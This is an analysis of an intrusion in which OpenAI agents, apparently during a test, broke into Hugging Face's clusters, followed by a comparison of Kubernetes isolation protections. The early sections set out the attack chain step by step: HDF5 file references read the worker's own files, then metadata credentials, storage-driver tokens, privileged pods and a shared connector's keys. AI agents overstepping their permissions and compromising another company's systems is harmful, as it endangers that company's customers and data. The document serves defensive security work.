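Hugging Face shows previews of the datasets people upload. To make a preview, a worker pod reads a configuration file that gives the location of the data, opens the data and returns the first rows.

OpenAI reports that the agents found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset on the site and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. The agents got in by using exposed tokens together with flaws in Hugging Face's software. Truffle Security had counted leaks of this kind in its scan.

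The agents first tried to make a worker fetch web addresses, including the metadata service's, an attack called server-side request forgery. It failed because the worker accepted only addresses on an approved list, according to *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by the identity-security company Delinea that quotes the timeline at length. The list did not cover files on the worker itself. The agents then uploaded a dataset in HDF5, a scientific format in which one file can refer to data in another, and made it refer to the worker's own files. The worker returned their contents as if they were rows of data.

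Those contents included the pod's environment variables, which held AWS keys and a password for an internal MongoDB database. None of the agents' code had run yet, and they had used only the worker's permission to read its own files. Two ordinary weaknesses made this possible. The worker trusted file locations that a stranger had supplied, and Hugging Face kept long-lived secrets in the pod's environment.

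A second flaw let the agents run code. The worker's template system, which fills in values in a text, also carried out instructions hidden in a dataset's description. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production workers.

### From the pod to the node

At 10:10 UTC on Saturday, July 11, the agents read the service-account token that Kubernetes had placed in the pod. They also obtained the node role's credentials from the metadata service and exchanged them for the node's Kubernetes identity, as Wiz had done in 2024. EKS allows this exchange because it accepts the node role's credentials as proof that the caller is a node. The weakness at this step was that pods could reach the metadata service.

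ZenML, which makes machine-learning software, reports that the agents used version 2 of the metadata service. If so, either the node had a hop limit of at least 2 or the pod used the node's own network.

Trinh and Nguyen showed in 2023 that a node's identity can be used to request tokens for the other pods on that node. The agents requested tokens for the storage driver, which attaches disks to pods. These tokens lasted 24 hours. Because Hugging Face had given the driver too broad a role, they let the agents create pods anywhere in the cluster. AWS warns customers about this kind of component.

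Hugging Face also had no admission policy to reject pods that requested full privileges or access to the node's files. According to noze, the agents created such a pod at 19:53, gained administrator rights on the node, and spread to eleven nodes. OpenAI's report says only that they had those rights on "at least one" node.

Six minutes after taking over the node, the agents logged in to the MongoDB database with the password they had found earlier, by a different route, in the worker's environment. The password had no expiry date, so it still worked.

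### One secret with 136 keys

Between 20:23 and 21:32, the agents read the cluster's stored secrets, one of which held 136 keys. Kubernetes grants access to a secret as a whole, so anyone allowed to read one of those keys could read them all. According to Delinea, Hugging Face traces everything the agents did for the rest of that day and the next to this step.

The figure of 136 covers only that one secret, and the loss also included the credentials in the worker's environment. Hugging Face's first automated scan of the recorded traffic found about a quarter of the exposed secrets that a fuller analysis later recovered.

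One of the 136 was a key for Tailscale, whose software joins a company's computers into a private network. Hugging Face had created this reusable key for the machines that automatically test its software, and any device that joined with it could reach the internal testing network. The agents used it to enroll devices 181 times. Tailscale says the agents exploited no flaw in its product, but that it should have been able to prevent this, because customers can let such machines join with a workload identity instead of a stored key.

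Another key belonged to an internal connector that gave access to several clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector one credential for all of them and had put its account in system:masters, a Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. The agents first used this credential at 22:43 and became administrators of two clusters within one second. The excessive permission was easy to grant and probably caused no visible trouble until somebody stole the credential. SecureLayer7, a security company, estimates that the agents took about 13 hours to get from the first worker pod to control of several clusters.

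The two companies describe the extent of that control differently. In Delinea's account of the timeline, the agents reached most of the clusters where the connector had these rights. OpenAI reports that they gained administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and created a privileged pod in another. The accounts may differ partly because one company counted access the agents could have used and the other counted access they did use. Both accounts indicate that the damage spread beyond the first cluster.

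The stolen secrets also included a signing key for identity tokens, which is more useful to an attacker than any single token because its holder can create new tokens that pass every check. Credentials for a GitHub application gave the agents permission to change internal source code.

### What the agents read and changed

| Finding | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agents read five customer datasets connected with the test | Hugging Face's logs and records recovered from the agents | Hugging Face inferred the connection from the datasets' names and files |
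| They read an internal database of operational records but did not change it | The database's audit log for the whole period; network records show no bulk copying | They could still have copied small amounts |
| They made no unauthorized change to source code | A review of changes, branches and automated workflows | They had permission to make changes, and OpenAI says they downloaded four private repositories |
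| Published packages and container images are intact | Their digital fingerprints match the expected ones | Very little |
| They used forged identity tokens only on their own private datasets | The uses that Hugging Face observed | A token signed with the real key looks genuine |

The customer records involved were information about searches on the dataset service. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

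Hugging Face seems to have become more careful in describing the five datasets. The text in skybrian's extracts says they contained challenge solutions, while the version Schneier quoted on August 3 says their names and files "suggest a connection" to the challenges. The small change separates what the agents opened from what Hugging Face inferred about it.

The claim about source code is also easy to overstate. Dubach (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorized change in released software does not mean the agents lacked write access. Comparing fingerprints can show that a package is unchanged, but not whether someone read the private code behind it.

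noze noted in its summary of the timeline that no outside forensic report had confirmed the findings. The timeline wasn't wholly independent of OpenAI either, since Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to it. OpenAI later had the security company CrowdStrike check key findings of its own investigation. Both companies have reasons to play down the damage, but they worked partly from different records and agree on the main steps, including several that embarrass them. The credential chain is therefore much better documented than any of the October breaches. The list of things the agents did not touch is somewhat less certain, because it depends on complete logs.

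Several controls limited the intrusion. The node role's policy denied every attempt to make changes through AWS, and other controls denied 84 operations against the credential store and cluster keys. Hugging Face's main production database accepted connections only from approved addresses, so the agents never reached it. An execution policy also blocked their attempt to run a malicious script in the system that builds and tests software, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026).

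AWS denied the agents' destructive requests, but the agents had marked them as dry runs, for which AWS reports whether the caller has permission without carrying out the action. If the role had been too powerful, the agents would have learned that, but the requests still would have changed nothing.

### The alert that did not reach the on-call team

Hugging Face's software for monitoring running programs and its system for collecting security logs both produced signals of the intrusion. noze writes that nobody combined these signals, but the passage Delinea quotes says an AI system did combine them and recognized an attack. According to that passage, Hugging Face "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality" and so did not call its on-call team. The July 16 disclosure also says the combined signals revealed the compromise.

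The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, July 13, about 52 hours after the agents read the first service-account token. Cutting off access within ten hours of that read would have kept them from the 136 keys, and doing so within twelve would still have kept them from the connector.

According to Delinea, the agents used the node role's temporary credentials from IP addresses at two outside hosting companies. Amazon's GuardDuty can report this pattern, and customers can write a policy that refuses such requests, but nothing in Hugging Face's systems checked where requests came from before granting access.

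### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing and rebuilt the compromised nodes. It blocked every pod from the metadata service, gave workload identities to workloads that lacked them, and tightened the admission rules for new pods. It shut down the shared connector and began rebuilding it. Serious alerts must now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company also promised stricter limits on where credentials work and tools to flag tokens that appear in unexpected places.

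Replacing credentials was probably the largest job. Hugging Face replaced all the tokens and credentials its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuilt one core cluster from scratch as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their own access tokens. Delinea, which sells software for managing credentials, argues that Hugging Face had to replace them all because it used long-lived shared keys and could not prove where each one had been used. The argument suits Delinea's business, but it is sound, because with a separate short-lived credential for each cluster, Hugging Face could have limited the search to the clusters where a stolen one worked.

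Blocking the metadata service would have cut off the route the agents took from the pod to the node's identity, and from there to the storage driver's tokens. It would not have protected the AWS keys and database password in the worker's environment, which the agents obtained before they could run any code.

### What recurred after 2024

The first half of the chain closely matches Wiz's test. Both times, code in a pod obtained the node role from the metadata service, exchanged it for the node's identity and used Kubernetes to reach secrets. Wiz had recommended a hop limit to prevent pods from obtaining the node role, but two years later at least one group of production pods could still do so.

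Hugging Face may still have heeded the warning and made a repair that worked. Wiz had started from the Inference API, while the agents started from the workers that process datasets, so Hugging Face may have protected the first service and overlooked the second. Or it may have protected both, then lost the protection when it replaced nodes or changed a launch template, since AWS's default hop limit depends on how a customer creates a node. The decision in 2026 to block access for all workloads suggests that the earlier protection had gaps, but does not show how they arose.

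In the second half of the chain, the agents went further than Wiz, which had stopped after finding secrets that it believed could open other customers' data. The agents used the secrets they found, and the connector's excessive rights let them spread from one compromised cluster to several. Wiz's report does not indicate whether that connector existed in 2024.

The node role seems to have been fairly restricted in 2026, at least in what it could change in AWS, so it might well have passed an AWS permissions survey like Datadog's.

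### Ordinary mistakes or automated persistence

Many security specialists see the incident as a familiar kind of security failure, even though the intruder was unfamiliar. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a failure of security operations rather than a result about AI's abilities, though the argument is mostly about OpenAI's test environment. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* applies the argument to Hugging Face's side. It says the intrusion relied mostly on exposed service credentials and that established remedies still apply, such as narrow permissions and credentials that expire.

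The record indicates that after the agents entered the pod, every step in the main chain used a permission that Hugging Face or its suppliers had granted. People had already carried out the first part of that chain at the same company. Delinea counts 271 actions in the three phases in which the agents moved through the internal systems, about 1.5% of the total. A skilled person could have typed that many commands over a weekend, but would also have needed time to work out which ones to type.

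Hugging Face agrees that a capable human could have found the same flaws, but argues that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." The agents could test more routes, replace failed ones faster, and leave far more evidence for investigators to sort. In *Attacker Work Effort Finally Has a Unit*, dyb attributes the agents' access to the volume of their attempts, most of which failed.

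Persistence matters more when a weakness is rare. If a route works once in a thousand independent attempts, ten attempts have about a 1% chance of success, and 3,000 have about a 95% chance. Finding two unknown flaws in the dataset workers seems to be this kind of problem, and the agents changed their approach after the list of approved addresses blocked them. The later steps seem to have depended less on persistence, because a metadata service that accepts requests from pods will respond to the first one, and an administrator's credential works on the first attempt.

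The effect of the agents' speed is harder to separate from that of Hugging Face's slow response. From July 11 onward, the recovered actions average about 200 an hour, or one every 18 seconds. One person could not sustain nearly that rate through two nights, but an ordinary attack script can work much faster. The alert also did not reach the on-call team over the weekend. A human intruder who took three times as long as the agents to reach the connector could still have done so before Hugging Face cut off access.

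The number of agents also makes the attack harder to compare with one by humans. METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), although early accounts describe a single agent. A fair human comparison would be a large team or a criminal group with good automation, but no such team attacked the same systems.

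Hugging Face says the many failed attempts hid the successful path, which made the investigation harder. But each failed attempt was also a chance to notice the intrusion, and 84 denied requests involving the credential store and cluster keys should worry any security team. A patient person might have triggered far fewer denials.

Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, concludes that the best models without added safeguards will find an exploit if one exists. One successful intrusion can't establish that. The agents failed to reach the main production database, and nobody knows whether they missed a route to it.

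The misconfigurations explain why the intrusion did so much damage, and the agents' persistence helps explain how they got in and why the investigation took so much work. The two explanations are compatible, and Hugging Face gives both. Above all, automation makes it riskier to leave a known weakness for later. Tailscale says that security teams used to treat a store of 136 readable keys as a low priority. That made some sense when an intruder needed days of skilled work to reach the store, but here the agents were reading it about ten hours after they took their first token from a pod.

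## Which protections stop which route

A protection such as Hugging Face's new block on metadata requests closes one route to a credential, but an intruder can try another. A company therefore needs to know which route each protection closes, what it costs, and whether anyone has checked that it works.

There is little evidence that the protections work. Nobody seems to have tested the same attack on the same cluster with each protection turned on and then off, so most claims are inferred from documented designs. The existing measurements cover some of the costs, how many companies use a protection, and a few attacks.

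### Keeping pods away from the metadata service

On AWS, a hop limit of 1 keeps an ordinary pod from obtaining the node's credentials, provided the node also refuses version 1 of the metadata service. The setting is free, but it breaks programs in pods that rely on the service. HCLSoftware, which sells business software, recommends a limit of 2 on EKS so that pods start without delays. Following that advice for one product reopens the route for every ordinary pod on the node. Switching the metadata service off altogether is a worse option, since components such as the one that handles node shutdowns depend on it, according to AWS.

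Azure has a setting that blocks pods from reaching the metadata service, which all pods can reach by default. Microsoft's *Block pod access to the Azure Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) endpoint (preview)* describes the setting as a preview that is not meant for production. It doesn't work with the Azure Machine Learning extension or the AI toolchain operator, which AI teams are especially likely to use. It also doesn't work with Microsoft's container-monitoring add-on or Azure Policy, so a customer may have to give up one protection to get another. Changing the setting could interrupt a long training job, because on clusters with Kubernetes 1.37 or later the change immediately rebuilds the nodes, according to Microsoft's *Release Notes* (2026) for August 7.

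#### Why a network rule may do nothing

An administrator can also write a Kubernetes network policy that lets pods send traffic anywhere except the metadata address. Kubernetes accepts the policy whether or not the cluster's network plugin enforces it, so a useless rule looks the same as a working one. There are several ways for it to fail:

- The plugin may lack the feature. KodeKloud's *Network Policies*, a set of training notes, lists Calico as enforcing policies, AWS's plugin as doing so once someone turns the feature on, and Flannel as needing an extension.
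- The plugin may enforce other rules but ignore this one. SCHUTZWERK warns that some plugins don't apply policies to link-local addresses, the special range that includes the metadata address.
- The pod may be exempt. AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies* excludes pods that somebody created directly instead of through a controller such as a Deployment. It also excludes Windows nodes and any second network interface.
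- The rule may use an unsupported option. In that case, according to AWS, its plugin records an error in a log on the node and doesn't enforce the policy.

The exemption for directly created pods is a serious gap in a shared cluster. If tenants can create such pods, a hostile tenant can create one that the rule doesn't cover. This follows from AWS's documentation, and no published attack seems to have used the gap.

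In January 2025, a user on Microsoft's support forum reported that a rule blocking the metadata address worked for Linux pods on Azure but not for Windows pods. Administrators can check their own clusters by sending a harmless metadata request from an ordinary pod. Datadog Security Labs recommends a free tool that does this.

SCHUTZWERK points out that developers with full rights in their namespace can delete a policy there. AWS's plugin now supports cluster-wide policies, which let an administrator block traffic in a way that overrides any namespace policy.

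Pods on the node's own network bypass Azure's setting and Google's replacement metadata server, described below, as they do the hop limit. An operator who relies on any of these protections therefore has to reject tenants' pods configured to use that network.

### Giving each pod its own cloud identity

Many pods need some cloud access, so an operator who blocks the node's credentials has to supply others. AWS, Google and Azure can all exchange a pod's Kubernetes service-account token for cloud credentials. AWS's older method, called IAM roles for service accounts, has four steps:

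1. Kubernetes signs a token that names the pod's namespace and service account, and places it in the pod as a file.
2. When the program uses an AWS service, AWS's software library sends the token to AWS.
3. AWS checks the signature and compares the names with the role's trust policy, which lists who may use the role.
4. If they match, AWS returns temporary credentials for that role.

In AWS's newer method, EKS Pod Identity, the pod sends its token to an agent on its node, and the agent gets the credentials from AWS and passes them back. AWS recommends this method for most customers because they don't have to register each cluster separately as an identity provider.

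Google's version also blocks the metadata route. According to Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE*, a substitute metadata server on every node intercepts a pod's request for credentials and returns a token for that pod's identity instead of the node's. Google's older filter hid some sensitive data but left the node's service account available to pods, according to Google Cloud's *Protecting cluster metadata*.

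On Azure, Microsoft's Entra Workload ID exchanges the pod's token for one from Entra, Azure's identity service.

| Method | What performs the exchange | Does it keep the node's credentials from pods? | A mistake that widens access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, IAM roles for service accounts | Library in the pod | No | Trusting a whole namespace instead of one service account |
| AWS, EKS Pod Identity | Agent on the node | No | Checking a service account's name without its namespace and cluster |
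| Google | Substitute metadata server on the node | Yes, except for pods on the node's network | Putting an untrusted team's cluster in the same project |
| Azure | Library in the pod | No, this needs the separate preview setting | Letting many service accounts share one Azure identity |

Within one project, Google treats service accounts with the same name and namespace as one identity, even if they are in different clusters. A team that controls one cluster can therefore create a service account with the same name and namespace as one in another cluster and gain its access. Google advises using separate projects or different namespace names.

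#### What an intruder in the pod still gets

An intruder who takes over a pod gets all the permissions of the pod's identity. If an inference pod can only read one bucket of models, the intruder can copy those models but can't open the company's customer database. That is much less than the intruder could reach through a node role with broad access, but AWS, Google and Azure leave customers to write the narrow permissions.

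The intruder can also copy the token and exchange it elsewhere, unless a policy restricts where requests may come from. On Azure, the Kubernetes token lasts an hour by default, and the Entra token lasts 24 hours. An intruder who copied a new Kubernetes token and exchanged it just before it expired would have access until about 25 hours after Kubernetes issued it. In AWS's worked example, the pod's token is valid for 24 hours.

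#### The dispute over EKS Pod Identity

In 2025, Trend Micro's *An Investigation of AWS Credential Exposure via Overprivileged Containers* showed two ways to steal credentials from EKS Pod Identity. The agent on each node sends credentials to pods over an unencrypted connection. In the first, a pod on the node's network read another pod's credentials from this connection. In the second, a pod that could also change the node's network settings took the agent's place and collected the tokens that other pods sent to it.

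Trend Micro reported both techniques to AWS, which replied that the behavior was "not a security issue, but rather expected behavior". AWS said both techniques fall within the node's trust boundary, a node is supposed to be able to use its pods' identities, and customers are responsible for limiting applications with elevated permissions.

AWS is right that an ordinary tenant's pod could not do this. A pod that can watch or reconfigure the node's network already has much of the node's power and can get the node's credentials from the metadata service anyway. CRN's *AWS’ EKS Kubernetes ‘Critical Security’ Flaw Exposes Credentials, Says Trend Micro* therefore overstates the problem for clusters that deny tenants these privileges.

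Trend Micro's finding still matters for monitoring and networking tools, which often have such privileges legitimately. An intruder who compromises one of these tools can collect the cloud credentials of the other pods on its node. An encrypted connection would have stopped the first technique, so customers bear a risk that AWS could reduce.

### Separating tenants' files

The main protection for shared files is identity-based mounting, which checks each client's AWS role, combined with a separate access point for each customer. SAP AI Core lacked this protection.

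Ordinary file permissions are weak protection on Amazon's EFS shares. By default, the shares accept whatever user number the client gives, according to AWS's *File and directory permissions*. A hostile pod can therefore give another customer's number. A client claiming to be root, the administrator, bypasses permission checks unless the owner's policy withholds root access, according to AWS's *Network File System (NFS) level users, groups, and permissions*. An EFS access point can replace the user number the client gives with a fixed one.

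EFS gives clients a reference, called a file handle, for each file they open. AWS's *Enforcing a root directory with an access point* notes that someone who can use a second access point might obtain a handle for a file outside the first one's folder. A tenant that may be hostile should therefore have permission to use only one access point. Giving each tenant a separate file system isolates tenants more strongly, but the operator then has more file systems to create, monitor and back up.

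An EFS policy can require clients to encrypt their connections, which protects files from eavesdroppers. Encryption on disk protects them from someone who obtains the disk. Neither stops a hostile pod that the share accepts as a legitimate client, because the service decrypts the files for it. Encryption separates tenants only if each tenant's files have a different key that other tenants' pods cannot use.

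These conclusions come from AWS's descriptions of how EFS works. Wiz's SAP test shows what happens without the protections, but Wiz didn't repeat the test with them in place.

### Protecting internal services

Requiring a login on every internal service protects those services even if a hostile pod can reach them over the network. At Replicate, a password kept Wiz's researchers from connecting directly to the Redis database, but the traffic was not encrypted, so they could still use another container's open connection. The extra work is mostly administrative, because somebody has to issue, renew and cancel a certificate or password for each program.

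A filter outside the tenant's pod can block services the tenant has no reason to use. It must block everything by default and allow only particular destinations. *Blocking Instance Metadata Service Access from Kubernetes Pods*, by the engineer dylanmtaylor, describes such a filter on a personal cluster on Oracle's cloud. Pods there can look up domain names and use the standard web ports, but they can't contact the metadata address.

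That filter would also block the file-share port that Wiz's researchers used at SAP. It would not block access to an internal service on a standard web port, or stop an intruder from sending a stolen key to a website. A stricter list would stop both, but AI jobs download packages and models from many places, so the operator would have to provide approved copies or keep extending the list. A service can also apply an address list itself, as Hugging Face's main production database did. An intruder cannot weaken that list by changing things inside a pod.

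### Separating the machines

The protections above assume that the container's boundary holds. Microsoft's *Release Notes* (2026) for April 28 describe a Linux kernel flaw that let even an unprivileged, non-root pod become root on its node. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in its new node images, but customers had to upgrade existing nodes to get the fix.

Giving each pod its own virtual machine protects against such flaws because each pod then has its own kernel. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the overhead by comparing Confidential Containers, which gives each pod an encrypted virtual machine, with the paper's own design, in which many pods share one.

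| Measurement | One virtual machine per pod | Many pods in one virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Extra memory for each idle pod | About 2,075 MB | About 2 MB |
| Memory for the shared platform | Not applicable | 793 MB |
| Average time to start a pod, over five runs | 8.85 seconds | 6.25 seconds |

With 20 pods, the separate machines would need about 41.5 GB of memory before doing any work, compared with about 0.8 GB for the shared machine. The researchers were testing a competitor to their own design. They used encrypted virtual machines, so an ordinary sandbox may need less memory. The comparison doesn't test whether either design stops an escape.

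The test pods ran no workload and had no GPUs. Testing with GPUs was left for future work. For a training job that runs for hours, 2.6 extra seconds at the start hardly matter, and 2 GB is a small part of a large GPU machine's memory. Idle processors are likely to be a greater drawback for GPU work.

Dedicated nodes add little cost for large training jobs but a lot for notebooks and small inference services. A training job that fills a whole machine would not have shared it anyway. But if seven customers each need a seventh of a GPU to run a small model, they could all share one. Giving each customer a separate machine with one GPU takes seven GPUs and leaves 86% of their capacity idle.

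Azure customers can divide certain NVIDIA H100 GPUs into smaller parts for several tenants, according to Microsoft's *Release Notes* (2026) for April 2. This saves GPU capacity, but dividing the GPU alone leaves pods on the same node sharing a kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can expose all of them.

#### Nodes, clusters and accounts

If each tenant has a separate node, an escape exposes only that tenant's pods and whatever the node itself can reach. The node's access can be broad because, according to AWS, some components on each node have Kubernetes permissions that extend beyond that machine. The storage driver at Hugging Face had such permissions.

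Separate clusters remove that route, provided no connector has credentials for all of them, as one did at Hugging Face. SCHUTZWERK recommends separate clusters for workloads with different levels of trust, or at least separate groups of nodes that fully block the metadata service. Separate cloud accounts provide stronger isolation. Tafani-Dereeper describes AWS accounts as an isolation boundary for permissions, so a role in one account has no access to another unless someone grants it. This separation leaves the operator with more idle capacity and more accounts to maintain.

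Practical advice used to favor weaker separation. *XI Commandments of Kubernetes Security* (Shamim, Bhuiyan and Rahman, 2020) reviewed 104 blog posts, videos and presentations and found 36 that recommended separate namespaces, 14 that recommended separate machines for sensitive workloads and only nine that recommended protecting metadata. These counts don't measure how well the advice worked, but they may help explain why so many shared clusters relied on namespaces.

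### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

In a real attack, AWS denied every change that the agents attempted with Hugging Face's node role, which is some evidence that narrow permissions help. Short credential lifetimes help only after the intruder loses access to the pod, because until then the intruder can keep requesting new credentials.

A data perimeter is a policy that refuses a valid credential when the request comes from an unexpected place. One that tied Hugging Face's node role to its private network would have refused the requests the agents sent from servers at outside hosting companies, but not the same requests sent from the compromised pod.

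In 2026, Datadog found data perimeters in 55% of organizations using AWS, up from 40% in 2025. Most had written them into policies for individual storage buckets.

| Where the organization had a perimeter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 40% | 55% |
| Storage bucket policies | 33% | 47% |
| Policies on private network connections to AWS services | 13% | 19% |
| Organization-wide limits on identities | 0.7% | 2.3% |
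| Organization-wide limits on resources | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The 55% figure overstates how many organizations would stop a thief. Datadog counted an organization if even one policy contained any of a list of conditions, so a company with one protected bucket and a hundred unprotected ones would count. Some of the conditions check only which organization an identity belongs to. A stolen role still belongs to its owner's organization, so these conditions would accept it from anywhere. Datadog examined the policies but did not test whether they refused stolen credentials.

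According to Google's documentation, Google Cloud's perimeter product doesn't enforce its rules on requests made under workload identities that cross from one perimeter to another.

### Confidential computing and the machine's operator

Confidential computing encrypts a program's memory while the program runs. It mainly protects a customer from the company that operates the machine, so it doesn't solve all of these problems. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) shows this with a Kubernetes design developed at the company Confidential.ai.

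C8s runs workloads in virtual machines whose memory the processor encrypts. At startup, the processor measures the software and signs the result. A separate key service checks the signed measurement and releases the customer's decryption keys only if the software is what the customer expected. A cloud engineer who controls the underlying machine therefore sees encrypted memory and can't swap in different software unnoticed.

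The design is meant to protect workloads even if the cloud provider's software, the Kubernetes control plane or privileged operators are hostile. It depends on the hardware manufacturer being trustworthy and on whoever houses the machine not physically attacking it. Asad and colleagues state that an attacker can still exploit a bug in the workload itself. A malicious package inside an inference pod would run in the same encrypted memory as the model and could use the pod's credentials.

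C8s is designed never to place released keys in Kubernetes secrets, so an intruder with a node's Kubernetes identity would not find them there. This protection depends on the customer moving its secrets into the key service.

Yang and colleagues also treat the person who supplies a pod as an adversary. To guard against that person, they rely largely on other methods, including restricted user accounts and a lock that permanently stops a node from accepting privileged pods. When they tested the lock, the node accepted a privileged system component before it was locked and refused a pod that asked for the node's network afterward. An attempt by one pod to claim another's identity also failed. These are among the few controlled tests of protections against a hostile pod, although the designers ran them on their own system.

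### Protections and routes compared

In the table, "container escape" means an intruder becomes root on the node. "Stored secret" means a long-lived key inside the compromised pod.

| Protection | Metadata | File share | Internal service | Container escape | Stored secret | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop limit of 1, version 2 required | Stops ordinary pods | No | No | No | No | Design; programs in one operator's pods lost access |
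| Network rule against the metadata address | Stops if enforced | No | No | No | No | Design; one user's test worked on Linux and failed on Windows |
| Workload identity | Stops on Google only | No | No | No | Can replace cloud keys | Design |
| Role and access point for each tenant | No | Stops | No | Limits to tenants on the node | No | Design |
| Login on each service | No | No | Stops direct access | No | No | Design; Wiz's test at Replicate |
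| Strict filter outside the pod | Stops if enforced | Stops if the pod doesn't need the share | Stops | No | No | Design; a related control held at Hugging Face |
| Virtual machine for each pod | No | No | No | Stops kernel flaws | No | Design; cost measured |
| Separate nodes | Limits to the tenant's pods | No | No | Limits, if node components have narrow permissions | No | Design; mixed results in tests of Azure |
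| Separate cluster and account | Limits to the tenant | Stops if the share is separate too | Stops if the services are separate too | Limits to the tenant | No | Design |
| Narrow permissions | Limits the loss | No | No | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Design; held at Hugging Face |
| Data perimeter | Stops use from outside | No | No | Stops use from outside | Stops use from outside, if it covers the key | Adoption measured; effect from design |

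If an intruder compromises a pod, no protection in the table stops them from reading a secret that the pod needs in readable form. The best remedy is to replace the secret with a workload identity that has narrow permissions, but a password for another company's service may have no such replacement.

### One hostile pod among 200

Suppose each pod in the earlier cluster, which has 10 nodes with 20 pods each, belongs to a different customer. Each customer has one secret and one folder on a shared file system. The cluster also has an installer that has full control and requires no login, like the one at SAP. One customer is hostile and controls one pod.

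The table adds protections from top to bottom and shows the number of customers whose secrets or folders the hostile pod can reach by each route. Every count includes the hostile customer. The counts come from reasoning about the design, not from an experiment.

| Protection added | Metadata | Installer | File share | Kernel flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Workload identity for every pod, using AWS's methods | 20 | 200 | 200 | 20 |
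| Hop limit of 1, version 2 required | 1 | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Login on the installer | 1 | 1 | 200 | 20 |
| Role and access point for each customer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Separate node for each customer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Workload identities alone do not help here, because the hostile pod can still obtain the node's identity. The hop limit blocks that route, but the installer still gives access to all 200 customers. Even if the company also adds a login to the installer, the pod can still open all 200 folders, so the three changes together leave just as many customers at risk.

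A strict network filter outside the pod would block both the metadata and installer routes. It could not block the file share route, because each pod needs the share for its own data and the filter can't distinguish between folders. The company would still need a separate role and access point for each customer.

After that, the hostile customer needs a kernel flaw or another container escape to reach the 19 other customers on the node. A customer who can submit ten randomly placed jobs would land on an average of 6.5 nodes and could reach about 130 customers. Giving each customer a separate node cuts that number to one, but requires 200 smaller nodes instead of 10. If the 200 pods belonged to only 10 customers with 20 pods each, the company could give each customer a node without buying more.

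The final count of one also assumes that the components on each node have narrow permissions. If a storage driver can create pods anywhere in the cluster, as at Hugging Face, an escape could again expose all 200 customers. A data perimeter would not change any number in the table, because the hostile pod can send its requests from inside the trusted network.
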